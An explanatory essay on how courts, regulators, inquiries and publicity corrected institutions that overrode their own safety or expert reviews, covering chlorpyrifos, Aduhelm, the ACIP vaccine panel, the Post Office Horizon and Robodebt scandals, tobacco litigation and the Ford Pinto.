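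The words "leave in effect" removed the obstacle that usually defeats people who complain about an agency's inaction. Refusing the petition left the tolerances in force, so the EPA needed a finding of safety to refuse it. The EPA wanted more time to study chlorpyrifos, which would be a respectable reason under many statutes. But because of the words "only if" in this one, an agency that doesn't know whether a residue is safe can't go on allowing it. The words "shall modify or revoke" left the EPA with only those two lawful choices. The act also lets the agency answer a petition with a final rule and no further public comment, so the judges could demand one within 60 days. Northfield's tenant would have a much easier case if Congress had said that a battery could stay on sale only if the regulator determined that it was safe.

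Judge Jay Bybee dissented. He thought his colleagues had misread the act by making the EPA lose whenever the evidence was inconclusive, and had overruled the agency on technical evidence within its expertise. He also warned that the 60-day deadline would probably determine which of the two options the EPA chose, because working out new tolerances takes longer than revoking the old ones.

He was right about the deadline. The EPA revoked all the tolerances, and a manufacturer and several growers' groups challenged the ban. The act lets challengers file in the appeals court for the region where they are based, so the growers didn't have to return to the judges who had forced the EPA to act. According to the EPA's website, the Eighth Circuit held that the agency should have considered keeping some tolerances in modified form. EPA staff had listed eleven crops as candidates in December 2020. The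 highway safety agency had lost *State Farm* for much the same reason.

All the tolerances came back into force, but the market didn't fully recover. Corteva, the largest manufacturer, had stopped making chlorpyrifos in 2020, and California and the European Union had already announced bans. Agriculture Dive calls the EPA's December 2024 proposal "somewhat symbolic" because manufacturers have agreed since 2022 to produce chlorpyrifos only for the eleven crops. Those crops, which include apples, citrus, soybeans and wheat, accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos farmers applied between 2014 and 2018.

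In 2026, nineteen years after the petition, farmers in most states can still spray chlorpyrifos on the crops that accounted for most of its use. In the Office of Rep. Fischbach's *Letter to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Chlorpyrifos Accessibility*, members of Congress now press the EPA to give growers more access, arguing that the agency's own risk assessments support continued use. The petitioners have got roughly half of what they wanted, and it's hard to say how much of that is due to the courts rather than to state bans and falling sales.

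### Aducanumab

Nobody asked a court to cancel the FDA's approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, sold as Aduhelm. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers considered two large trials, only one of which seemed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline. The FDA asked them whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. Whether the drug worked also determined whether its risks were worth taking, since about 40% of patients on the high dose had developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms.

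The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 under accelerated approval, a route it hadn't put to the advisers. This route lets the agency accept an indirect sign of benefit if the company agrees to run another trial. Aducanumab clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA decided that this was reasonably likely to help patients. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency wasn't relying on amyloid in this way. Three of the advisers resigned within days of the approval, and some large hospitals said they wouldn't give patients the drug.

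In December 2020, the advocacy group Public Citizen began asking the health department's inspector general to investigate the FDA's work with Biogen. The inspector general began an investigation in August 2021, two months after two House committees had opened their own. After 18 months, the committees' staff reported in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022) that the FDA had broken its own guidance and that the approval process was "rife with irregularities" (Aboulenein, *Congressional report*, 2022). Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

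By then Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, had already settled whether Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, would be widely used. In April 2022 it limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, but Medicare decides whether to pay for it, under a separate legal test of whether the treatment is "reasonable and necessary". Most Alzheimer's patients are on Medicare, and Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year before halving it. Biogen gave up most of its sales effort within weeks of Medicare's decision and abandoned the drug in January 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* lists insurers' refusals to cover the drug and the resignation of Biogen's chief executive among the results of the approval and launch.

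Medicare's decision came ten months after the approval, far sooner than any of the lawsuits over Plan B or chlorpyrifos got results. The committees' report came eight months after the decision, so it can't have caused it, though the inquiry and the resignations had made the advisers' objections hard to miss. The FDA never reversed the approval, so strictly speaking this wasn't a correction of the FDA, even if the outcome for patients was the one the advisers wanted.

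A lawsuit would probably have failed anyway. Patients and doctors who doubt a drug can decline to take or prescribe it, so they have no obvious injury that would give them standing to sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors who brought it lacked standing.

Medicare's remedy also had a drawback, because its limits on coverage applied to every drug of the same type that came through accelerated approval, including lecanemab, which had better trial results. The FDA's advisers unanimously agreed in June 2023 that a further trial confirmed lecanemab's benefit, but Medicare did not pay for most patients' treatment until the drug won full approval in July.

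### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. Several federal laws make insurers and public programmes cover the vaccines it recommends, so its votes affect what patients pay. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he began appointing new ones.

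The dismissed members had issued no review for him to override. The new members gave advice he was happy to follow. In December, for example, they voted 8 to 3 in favor of ending the general recommendation that babies get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. In January 2026, officials cut the number of vaccines the government routinely recommends for all children from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee.

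The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over an earlier change to COVID vaccine recommendations, and they added these later decisions to the case as they happened. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled, in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that the groups would probably win their challenges to the childhood schedule and the new appointments, for two main reasons. First, officials had bypassed ACIP, even though several statutes tie insurance coverage to its recommendations, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families explains in *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). Second, Kennedy had replaced the committee's members without the usual screening, probably in breach of a law that requires advisory committees to be balanced.

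Murphy suspended the new schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and all the new committee's votes, according to AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026). He didn't reinstate the old members, but the older recommendations came back into force because this kind of suspension in effect sets the suspended actions aside while the case goes on.

The government appealed in April, but only over the appointments. Its lawyers complained in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, said he couldn't see how a judge was qualified to assess the members' expertise, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. Tdefender is the news outlet of a group that opposes the ruling and wants to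 join the case.

The appeal judges expressed doubts about Murphy's order at a hearing on 6 October. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy hadn't explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, or what harm this was meant to prevent. The appeals court could therefore overturn this part of the order for inadequate explanation, as courts do with agency decisions, even if Murphy was right about the appointments.

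The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026. Without the 13 members, ACIP can't issue recommendations, and it hasn't met since December 2025. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a commentary hostile to the ruling, reports that the government has begun seeking nominations for new members and that the next meeting is due in February 2027. A government lawyer told the appeal judges that any new committee would end up straight back in court, but experts quoted in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* say nothing stops Kennedy from appointing members properly.

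The stalemate can make new vaccines harder for patients to get. In August the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over, but if ACIP doesn't recommend it by the end of 2026, insurers won't have to cover it until at least January 2029. In some states pharmacists can't give a vaccine without ACIP's recommendation. Murphy's order has protected the old experts' advice on existing vaccines, but nobody can produce the same kind of advice on new ones.

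### Why some corrections lasted

The owl's listing and the end of Plan B's age limit both survived changes of government. In both disputes, the agency's scientists had left its leaders with almost no scientific argument, and the law gave them little else to rely on. Reversing either result in court would have required new evidence. The growers who challenged the chlorpyrifos ban didn't need any, because they could use the EPA's own list of eleven crops.

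How the agency carried out the correction also mattered. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing the owl, took public comments for months and built a record that could withstand a lawsuit from the timber industry. The EPA had 60 days and took no comments. Judges naturally set a short deadline for an agency that has stalled for a decade, but a rushed rule is easier to overturn. A longer deadline might have saved part of the chlorpyrifos ban if the EPA had used the time to work out which uses were safe, though after fourteen years of delay the judges had little reason to expect that it would.

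The corrections were also more likely to last when the losing side had no reason to keep fighting. Teva stood to sell more pills without an age limit, and Biogen was losing money on a drug that few insurers would cover. Growers, however, had a reason to fight because they wanted a cheap insecticide back. The timber companies had just as much at stake and did fight, but under the Endangered Species Act their losses did not count when the Service decided whether the owl was threatened.

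Elections did not consistently help. The Service refused to list the owl under President Reagan and listed it under the first President Bush, though both were Republicans, and administrations of both parties kept an age limit on Plan B. A change of president brought the refusal to ban chlorpyrifos in 2017, and another preceded the ban in 2021. A lawsuit or petition that stays open for years gives both its supporters and its opponents more chances to find officials who agree with them.

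The vaccine ruling has few of these protections. It is preliminary, and the government wants to restore the policy. If Kennedy appoints a balanced committee through the usual procedure, its members could recommend much the same childhood schedule that Murphy suspended, and a court would have far fewer grounds to object.

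## What did it take to correct the Post Office and Robodebt computer scandals?

In most of the American disputes, outsiders knew early that an agency had rejected its experts' advice. But the UK's Post Office and the Australian government kept their reviewers' warnings private for years while using faulty computer systems to demand money from people who didn't owe it. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of them. In Britain, a lawsuit exposed the fault, and a television drama later pushed Parliament to quash most of the convictions. In Australia, a public outcry failed to stop the system, and lawsuits stopped it nearly three years later.

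### Horizon

Subpostmasters run most of Britain's post offices as self-employed contractors. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than they had in the till, the Post Office told them to pay the difference. Many who couldn't pay, or who signed inaccurate accounts so that they could open the next morning, were prosecuted for theft or false accounting. The Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, brought most of these prosecutions itself.

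Horizon had bugs that could show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office had a good chance to learn this in 2004, during a legal dispute with Julie Wolstenholme, a subpostmistress it had dismissed. An independent computer expert examined the records and concluded that her Horizon equipment was defective. The Post Office paid her £187,000 on confidential terms, so no judge ruled on the expert's report. Three years later it won a judgment against Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer. He went bankrupt over a shortfall of about £25,000 and legal costs of more than £300,000.

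In 2012, after MPs took up the subpostmasters' complaints, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no system-wide fault, but it also described defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office publicised the first finding. It then withheld many of the prosecution files the investigators asked for, and in March 2015 it dismissed the firm. In its last report, a month later, Second Sight said the Post Office had often taken people to court without finding out why the money seemed to be missing.

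A more damaging review stayed secret. A week after the interim report, Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled Post Office prosecutions, advised that past convictions might be unsafe because a Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in court had known about bugs and hadn't mentioned them. The Post Office heeded the warning for future defendants and all but stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence. But the people it had already convicted didn't see Clarke's advice until late 2020.

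### What the subpostmasters' lawsuit achieved

In 2017 a court allowed 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, to sue the Post Office as a group. Through disclosure, the English equivalent of discovery, they got evidence that Second Sight had never obtained. It included Fujitsu's log of known errors, which had thousands of entries and which the Post Office had at first dismissed as irrelevant. After years of denials, the Post Office also had to admit that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

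The Post Office lost the first trial, about its contracts, and then tried to have the judge removed during the second, about Horizon. In December 2019 it settled for £57.75 million. About £46 million of that went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case. The claimants received a little over £20,000 each on average, though many had lost far more.

Fortunately for the claimants, the second trial had already finished when they settled, and Justice Peter Fraser published his judgment five days later. He found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so, and he compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. If the Post Office had settled a year earlier, the claimants would probably have got some money and no ruling, as Wolstenholme did.

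The judgment helped reopen the criminal cases. A public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice sent dozens of them to the Court of Appeal, which quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. The judges called the prosecutions an "affront to the conscience of the court", as Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough* reports. The Post Office prosecuted 736 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 2000 and 2015, according to the magazine.

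### What the television drama achieved

After that the corrections slowed. Each person had to appeal separately, and many wanted nothing more to do with the courts. By the end of 2023 judges had overturned fewer than 100 of more than 900 convictions. At that pace, overturning the rest would have taken about another 25 years.

In the first week of January 2024, ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama. More than 10 million people watched it, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Within days the prime minister promised a new law. In May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland soon passed its own version.

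The government accepted that the Act, in clearing people quickly, would also clear some who had stolen money. The Act didn't help people whose appeals had already failed, or about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted. That department was still slow to review its cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

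Very little in the drama was new. Computer Weekly had first reported on the subpostmasters in 2009, and a public inquiry had been hearing evidence since 2022. The drama made the story vivid to people who had never followed it, and it aired in an election year, two advantages that campaigners can't count on having.

The government set up the inquiry in 2020 without the power to compel witnesses, and Bates refused to take part. The government later gave it that power, and Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* says his refusal played an important part in the decision.

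The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, covered the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and left blame for later. The inquiry found that some senior people at the Post Office knew the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The inquiry's chairman thought there was a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

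By June 2025 the government had paid subpostmasters more than £1 billion, about 17 times the 2019 settlement. Under one of its schemes, the original 555 claimants can accept £75,000 or ask for a full assessment. But the inquiry criticised the Post Office for treating claimants as opponents, and *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) still described the process as slow and adversarial. Police don't expect to send files to prosecutors before early 2028, and Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that a shortage of money could delay this by up to five more years.

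### Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname for an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments. A computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year.

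For example, a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for the next six months while she earns nothing. Averaged over the year, she earned A$500 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and to owe the government money, although she told the truth. Under Australian law, her benefits depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

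The agency had compared tax records before, but staff had used the differences only to choose about 20,000 files a year to investigate. The new scheme covered more than 860,000 possible overpayments from three years. People had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, and the agency usually added a 10% penalty.

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. This was a legal review rather than a safety review, but it identified the flaw that later caused the harm. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change. By early March the Cabinet proposal said no new legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging.

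A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later investigated this. Its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says the new proposal falsely claimed that nothing would change in how officials assessed income. The commission found that Morrison, who had since been prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal problem had disappeared. Morrison says he relied on wrong advice from his officials, and Australia's anti-corruption commission later found that he wasn't corrupt, according to the news agency AAP.

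### Why publicity failed in 2017

The full scheme started in September 2016, and by January 2017 the Australian press was full of stories about people with false debts. One was about a young man's suicide. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then. Instead, ministers defended it and attacked people who complained.

While the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was looking into Robodebt, the Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman didn't question the scheme's legality, and he concluded that it calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers then cited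 the report whenever anyone challenged them. An outside review can therefore make an override harder to correct if the institution controls what the reviewer sees.

In 2018 the department asked an outside law firm about averaging. In August the firm advised in a draft that the law didn't permit it. The department never had the draft finalised and didn't act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving officials who receive draft legal advice three months either to finalise it or to record why they haven't.

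### How to lose without a ruling

The government had already been losing cases in private. People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which didn't publish its first-stage welfare decisions. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which tribunal members questioned income averaging and about 114 in which they accepted it. Each time the government lost, officials corrected that person's debt but kept averaging other people's income.

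They could have appealed to the tribunal's second stage, which usually publishes its decisions, but they never did. In one case in May 2018, the recommendation was against appealing because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

In 2019 two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The government's lawyers advised that averaging couldn't prove the debt of the first woman, Madeleine Masterton. Officials recalculated her debt as zero, hoping the case would end, rather than defend averaging in court and risk a ruling against it.

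They tried much the same thing with the second, Deanna Amato. She had learned of her A$2,754 debt only when the government took her tax refund, because its letters had gone to an old address. InnovationAus reports that the agency wiped her debt in September as the case approached, but that the case continued. That month the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on court cases, also concluded that averaging couldn't normally prove a debt. The government conceded the week before the hearing. The court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged tax data wasn't enough to show that Amato owed money. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone.

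Conceding a case can therefore hide a problem or fix it quickly. The Masterton concession helped only Masterton, but the Amato concession stopped averaging for everyone, probably sooner than a trial and appeals would have. Both concessions, and the settlement of the next lawsuit, saved officials from explaining in court what they had known.

People with Robodebts had started a class action on the day of the November announcement. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of the case, the government promised to refund about A$750 million to 381,000 people and to cancel debts that others hadn't paid. It settled the rest of the case on the day the trial was due to begin, for A$112 million including legal costs.

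The claimants had alleged that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, but lacked the documents to prove it. Many of those documents came out only after a new government set up the royal commission in 2022. Two claimants then tried to reopen the settlement to sue for misfeasance in public office, roughly meaning that an official knowingly or recklessly abused their power. The government settled again in 2025, before the court heard the appeal.

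In June 2026 a judge cancelled the 2021 settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) thought the claim against the officials had become stronger for the years after 2017, but he didn't have to decide it to approve the settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is cancelled and refunded debts that people had never lawfully owed.

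Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that have significant implications for the law or government policy, and its president can send widespread problems to a senior panel. Kyrou thinks these rules would have prompted the tribunal to deal with Robodebt by March 2017, but he admits a department could still avoid the panel's decision by offering to settle.

### What the delays cost

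The amount of harm that followed the warnings depends on which warning one counts from.

| Warning | What eventually happened | Delay | Harm in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's report on Wolstenholme's branch, 2004 | The Post Office all but stops Horizon prosecutions, 2013 | 9 years | Roughly 450 prosecutions |
| Clarke's advice, July 2013 | Parliament quashes most remaining convictions, May 2024 | Nearly 11 years | Few new prosecutions, but hundreds of people live with unsafe convictions |
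| Legal advice on averaging, late 2014 | The government stops relying on averaging alone, November 2019 | 5 years | About A$1.76 billion in false debts for 433,000 people |
| Press outcry, January 2017 | The same | Nearly 3 years | Up to 330,000 of those 433,000 people |

The first figure assumes the Post Office prosecuted people at a steady rate of about fifty a year, and some of them may have been guilty. Fujitsu's staff knew about bugs before 2004, so an earlier starting point would also be fair. The last figure subtracts the about 99,000 people to whom the online system had already given averaged debts by late January 2017. It is probably a little too high, because an earlier manual version of the scheme had also produced some averaged debts.

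These figures don't include the people who died. Beach notes many documented deaths connected with Robodebt, and the new settlement lets some bereaved relatives claim for psychiatric illness.

### Would lawsuits alone have been enough?

Lawsuits were nearly enough to stop Robodebt and get people's money back. The government had ignored three years of bad press but gave way within months of Amato's case. Hardly anyone would pay for a Federal Court case over A$2,754, though, so a publicly funded legal service had to bring one. The lawsuits also didn't reveal what officials had known. That came out in the royal commission, and the second settlement, nearly five times the first, depended on the commission's evidence.

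The subpostmasters' lawsuit was less effective by itself. It proved that Horizon was unreliable, but it left most of the convictions in place and most of the claimants with large losses. It took the drama and the Act to overturn the convictions, and the government's compensation schemes have since paid far more than the settlement. But Parliament probably wouldn't have passed the Act without the lawsuit. Overturning hundreds of convictions by legislation was an extraordinary step, and ministers could justify it because a judge had already spent months examining Horizon and found it unreliable.

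The British correction was also harder because the Post Office had used its faulty figures to prosecute subpostmasters. An Australian minister could cancel hundreds of thousands of debts by announcing it, but no minister or Post Office executive could cancel a criminal conviction. Even after the Post Office admitted that it had been wrong, each convicted subpostmaster still needed a court or an Act of Parliament to clear their name.

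## Can lawsuits correct a company that disregarded its own safety research?

Ministers and judges could eventually undo what the Post Office and the Australian welfare agency had done. A private company's conduct is harder to correct, because nobody can ask a court to cancel its decision to sell a product. Cigarette makers, Ford and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept products on the market after their own research or tests pointed to a danger. Customers who sued them mostly got money or nothing. State attorneys general and a federal regulator obtained most of the changes in the companies' conduct, though they often relied on evidence that whistleblowers, journalists or earlier plaintiffs uncovered.

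### How a safety review becomes evidence

To win a negligence suit over a burned house, the owner of a Northfield battery has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Northfield only had to guard against harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen. The owner can use the engineers' report to show that the chief executive had a forecast of fires before the first battery went on sale. Without the report, the two sides could spend months arguing about whether anyone could have foreseen a fire.

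The report also helps her show that Northfield should have done more. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Northfield's redesign costs $40 million, while fires would cost $5 million a year, or $50 million if the batteries last ten years. On these figures, Northfield was negligent. Its lawyers would reply that a six-month delay also causes deaths in power cuts, which would raise B. A jury would have to decide which side's figures to believe.

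A manufacturer also has a duty to warn customers about dangers it knows or should know about. The engineers' report more or less proves Northfield knew. But Northfield could have met this duty with a leaflet telling people not to install the battery in hot rooms, and kept selling the same battery. The leaflet would even have helped Northfield in later lawsuits, because the company could have argued that the owner knew the risk and took it.

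Punitive damages require more than carelessness. In California, the owner would need clear and convincing evidence that Northfield acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which includes consciously disregarding people's safety. She would also have to tie that conduct to an officer, director or senior manager. A worried email between two engineers might show that the company should have known about the danger, but it wouldn't be enough for punitive damages. Evidence of an override often is enough, because it shows that someone in charge saw the warning and rejected it. The Supreme Court limited the amount in 2003, when it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

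The report is least useful for proving causation. A jury can't learn from it whether a particular fire started in the battery or the tumble dryer. A fire investigator may be able to determine that, but nobody can examine a case of lung cancer or depression and reliably pick out one cause from several.

### Test cases and sealed documents

Courts can't hold thousands of trials over one product, so a judge often picks a few cases, called bellwether trials, to go first. In the litigation against social media companies, a California judge chose nine out of thousands, according to enikos.gr's *Meta*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. Each verdict binds only the parties to that case, but it helps both sides estimate what the other claims are worth. If juries awarded $1 million in half the test cases and nothing in the rest, 2,000 similar claims would be worth about $1 billion, and the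 company might offer somewhat less to settle them all.

The company can distort this estimate by settling the test cases it expects to lose and fighting the others. Settling can also keep its documents private. Judges commonly let a company mark the documents it hands over in discovery as confidential, so the plaintiff's lawyers can read them but can't publish them. The public usually sees them only if a lawyer uses them in open court or someone persuades a judge to unseal them. A settlement before trial makes both less likely, and its terms may stop the plaintiff from discussing the case. She may have good reasons to accept, such as medical bills, but the next plaintiff may then have to fight for the same documents.

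### Tobacco

In January 1954, after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the main US cigarette companies published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to help pay for research. In the following years, their own scientists and lawyers privately accepted much of what the companies denied. In 1963, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

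Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. By the early 1990s, they and their families had filed hundreds of cases, and the industry hadn't paid damages in any of them. The companies argued that other things could have caused each smoker's cancer, and that smokers had chosen to smoke. The second argument grew stronger after health warnings became mandatory on cigarette packs in 1966. The companies also made every case as expensive as they could, and most plaintiffs' lawyers ran out of money.

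The family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died of lung cancer in 1984, came closest to winning. In 1988 a jury decided that she was 80% responsible for her own illness, but awarded her husband $400,000 because one company, Liggett, had vouched for its cigarettes in advertisements. An appeals court threw out the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal law on warning labels barred claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969, but still allowed some claims of fraud. The family dropped the case soon afterwards, after their lawyers had spent millions of dollars on it.

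The companies' position weakened in 1994, when an anonymous sender mailed copies of Brown & Williamson's documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages, including the 1963 memo. Brown & Williamson failed to get the papers back through the courts, and the university put them online in 1995.

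Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, and more than 40 states had followed by 1998. They wanted the companies to repay the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These suits avoided the problems that had defeated smokers' own lawsuits. The companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke, and a state could use statistics to show what smoking cost across its population without proving what had caused any one tumour.

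Minnesota used its lawsuit to get the documents as well as money. The companies handed over more than 30 million pages but withheld many others as confidential communications with their lawyers, which a plaintiff normally can't see. This protection doesn't cover communications that further a crime or fraud, and the judge ordered the release of about 39,000 documents on that ground. The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate, and the settlement kept the documents open to the public.

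In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled with 46 states; the other four had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying indefinitely after that. They also agreed to stop using cartoons, billboards and branded merchandise, to stop targeting young people, and to close the industry bodies that had cast doubt on the science. The settlement funded a large campaign against youth smoking.

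The main companies immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for much of the settlement. That was probably good for public health, because when prices rise, some smokers quit and fewer teenagers start. The share of US adults who smoked fell only from 25.5% in 1990 to 24.1% in 1998, then to about 21% by 2006 and 11.5% by 2021. Among high-school students, it fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. But states were also raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking indoors, so the settlement accounts for only part of the decline.

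The companies also offset some of the effects. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, mostly on discounts that made cigarettes cheaper again. Most states spent little of the money on helping people quit. The annual payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, so the states also gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

The federal government brought its own case against the tobacco companies under a racketeering law written for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court had already ruled that the law didn't allow the government to take $280 billion of past profits, so Kessler could only order changes to the companies' conduct. She banned descriptions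 such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. They appealed over the wording for years, and the first corrections didn't appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017. One stated that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans a day.

The lawsuits therefore made real changes to the companies' marketing and public statements. By the end, the companies were publicly saying what their own researchers had told them decades earlier, though cigarettes stayed on sale. Individual smokers have also done better in court since the documents came out, especially in Florida. In 2006 the state's supreme court let thousands of them rely on an earlier jury's findings that cigarettes were defective and that the companies had hidden the dangers. Each smoker still had to prove their own illness but did not have to prove the industry's conduct again.

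### The Ford Pinto

Ford launched the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. Ford had crash-tested prototypes before the launch, and their tanks leaked when the cars were hit from behind at about 20 miles an hour. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California motorway and another car ran into it. The Pinto caught fire, killing its driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw.

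In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The court cited evidence that Ford could have spent $15.30 a car to make the fuel tank safe in rear collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

By the time of the verdict, the Pinto was already notorious. In *Pinto Madness* (1977), an article in the magazine Mother Jones, Mark Dowie had accused Ford of calculating that it was cheaper to let people burn than to fix the car. His main evidence was a 1973 Ford memo, which put the cost of preventing certain fuel leaks at $11 a vehicle and compared it with the benefits:

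| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the fix | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137 million |

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz argued that most accounts misdescribe this memo. Ford wrote it for the highway safety agency, NHTSA, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. It covered all US cars and light trucks, not just Ford's, and it concerned leaks when a vehicle rolls over, whereas the danger in the Pinto came from rear collisions. The figures were meant to measure the cost to society, not what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits, and the $200,000 for a death came from NHTSA. The Grimshaw jury never saw the memo,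 because the judge had excluded it.

Schwartz also thought the car's reputation as a firetrap was exaggerated. Dowie had estimated that at least 500 people burned to death who would otherwise have survived, while NHTSA identified 27 deaths from fires after rear collisions. Across all accidents, the Pinto was about as dangerous as other small cars, though Schwartz accepted that it did worse than average in fires after rear collisions.

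But the jury in the case against Ford saw a 1971 engineering report that recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to add better fuel-tank protection across Ford's cars, including the Pinto, to save $20.9 million, so the case didn't depend on the famous memo. This delay is closer to an override in the sense used here, because Ford knew how to make its own car safer and put off doing so to save money. Weighing lives against costs isn't wrong in itself, but jurors who had seen photographs of a burned child were unlikely to think well of a company that had saved a few dollars a car. Executives may have learned not to write such calculations down.

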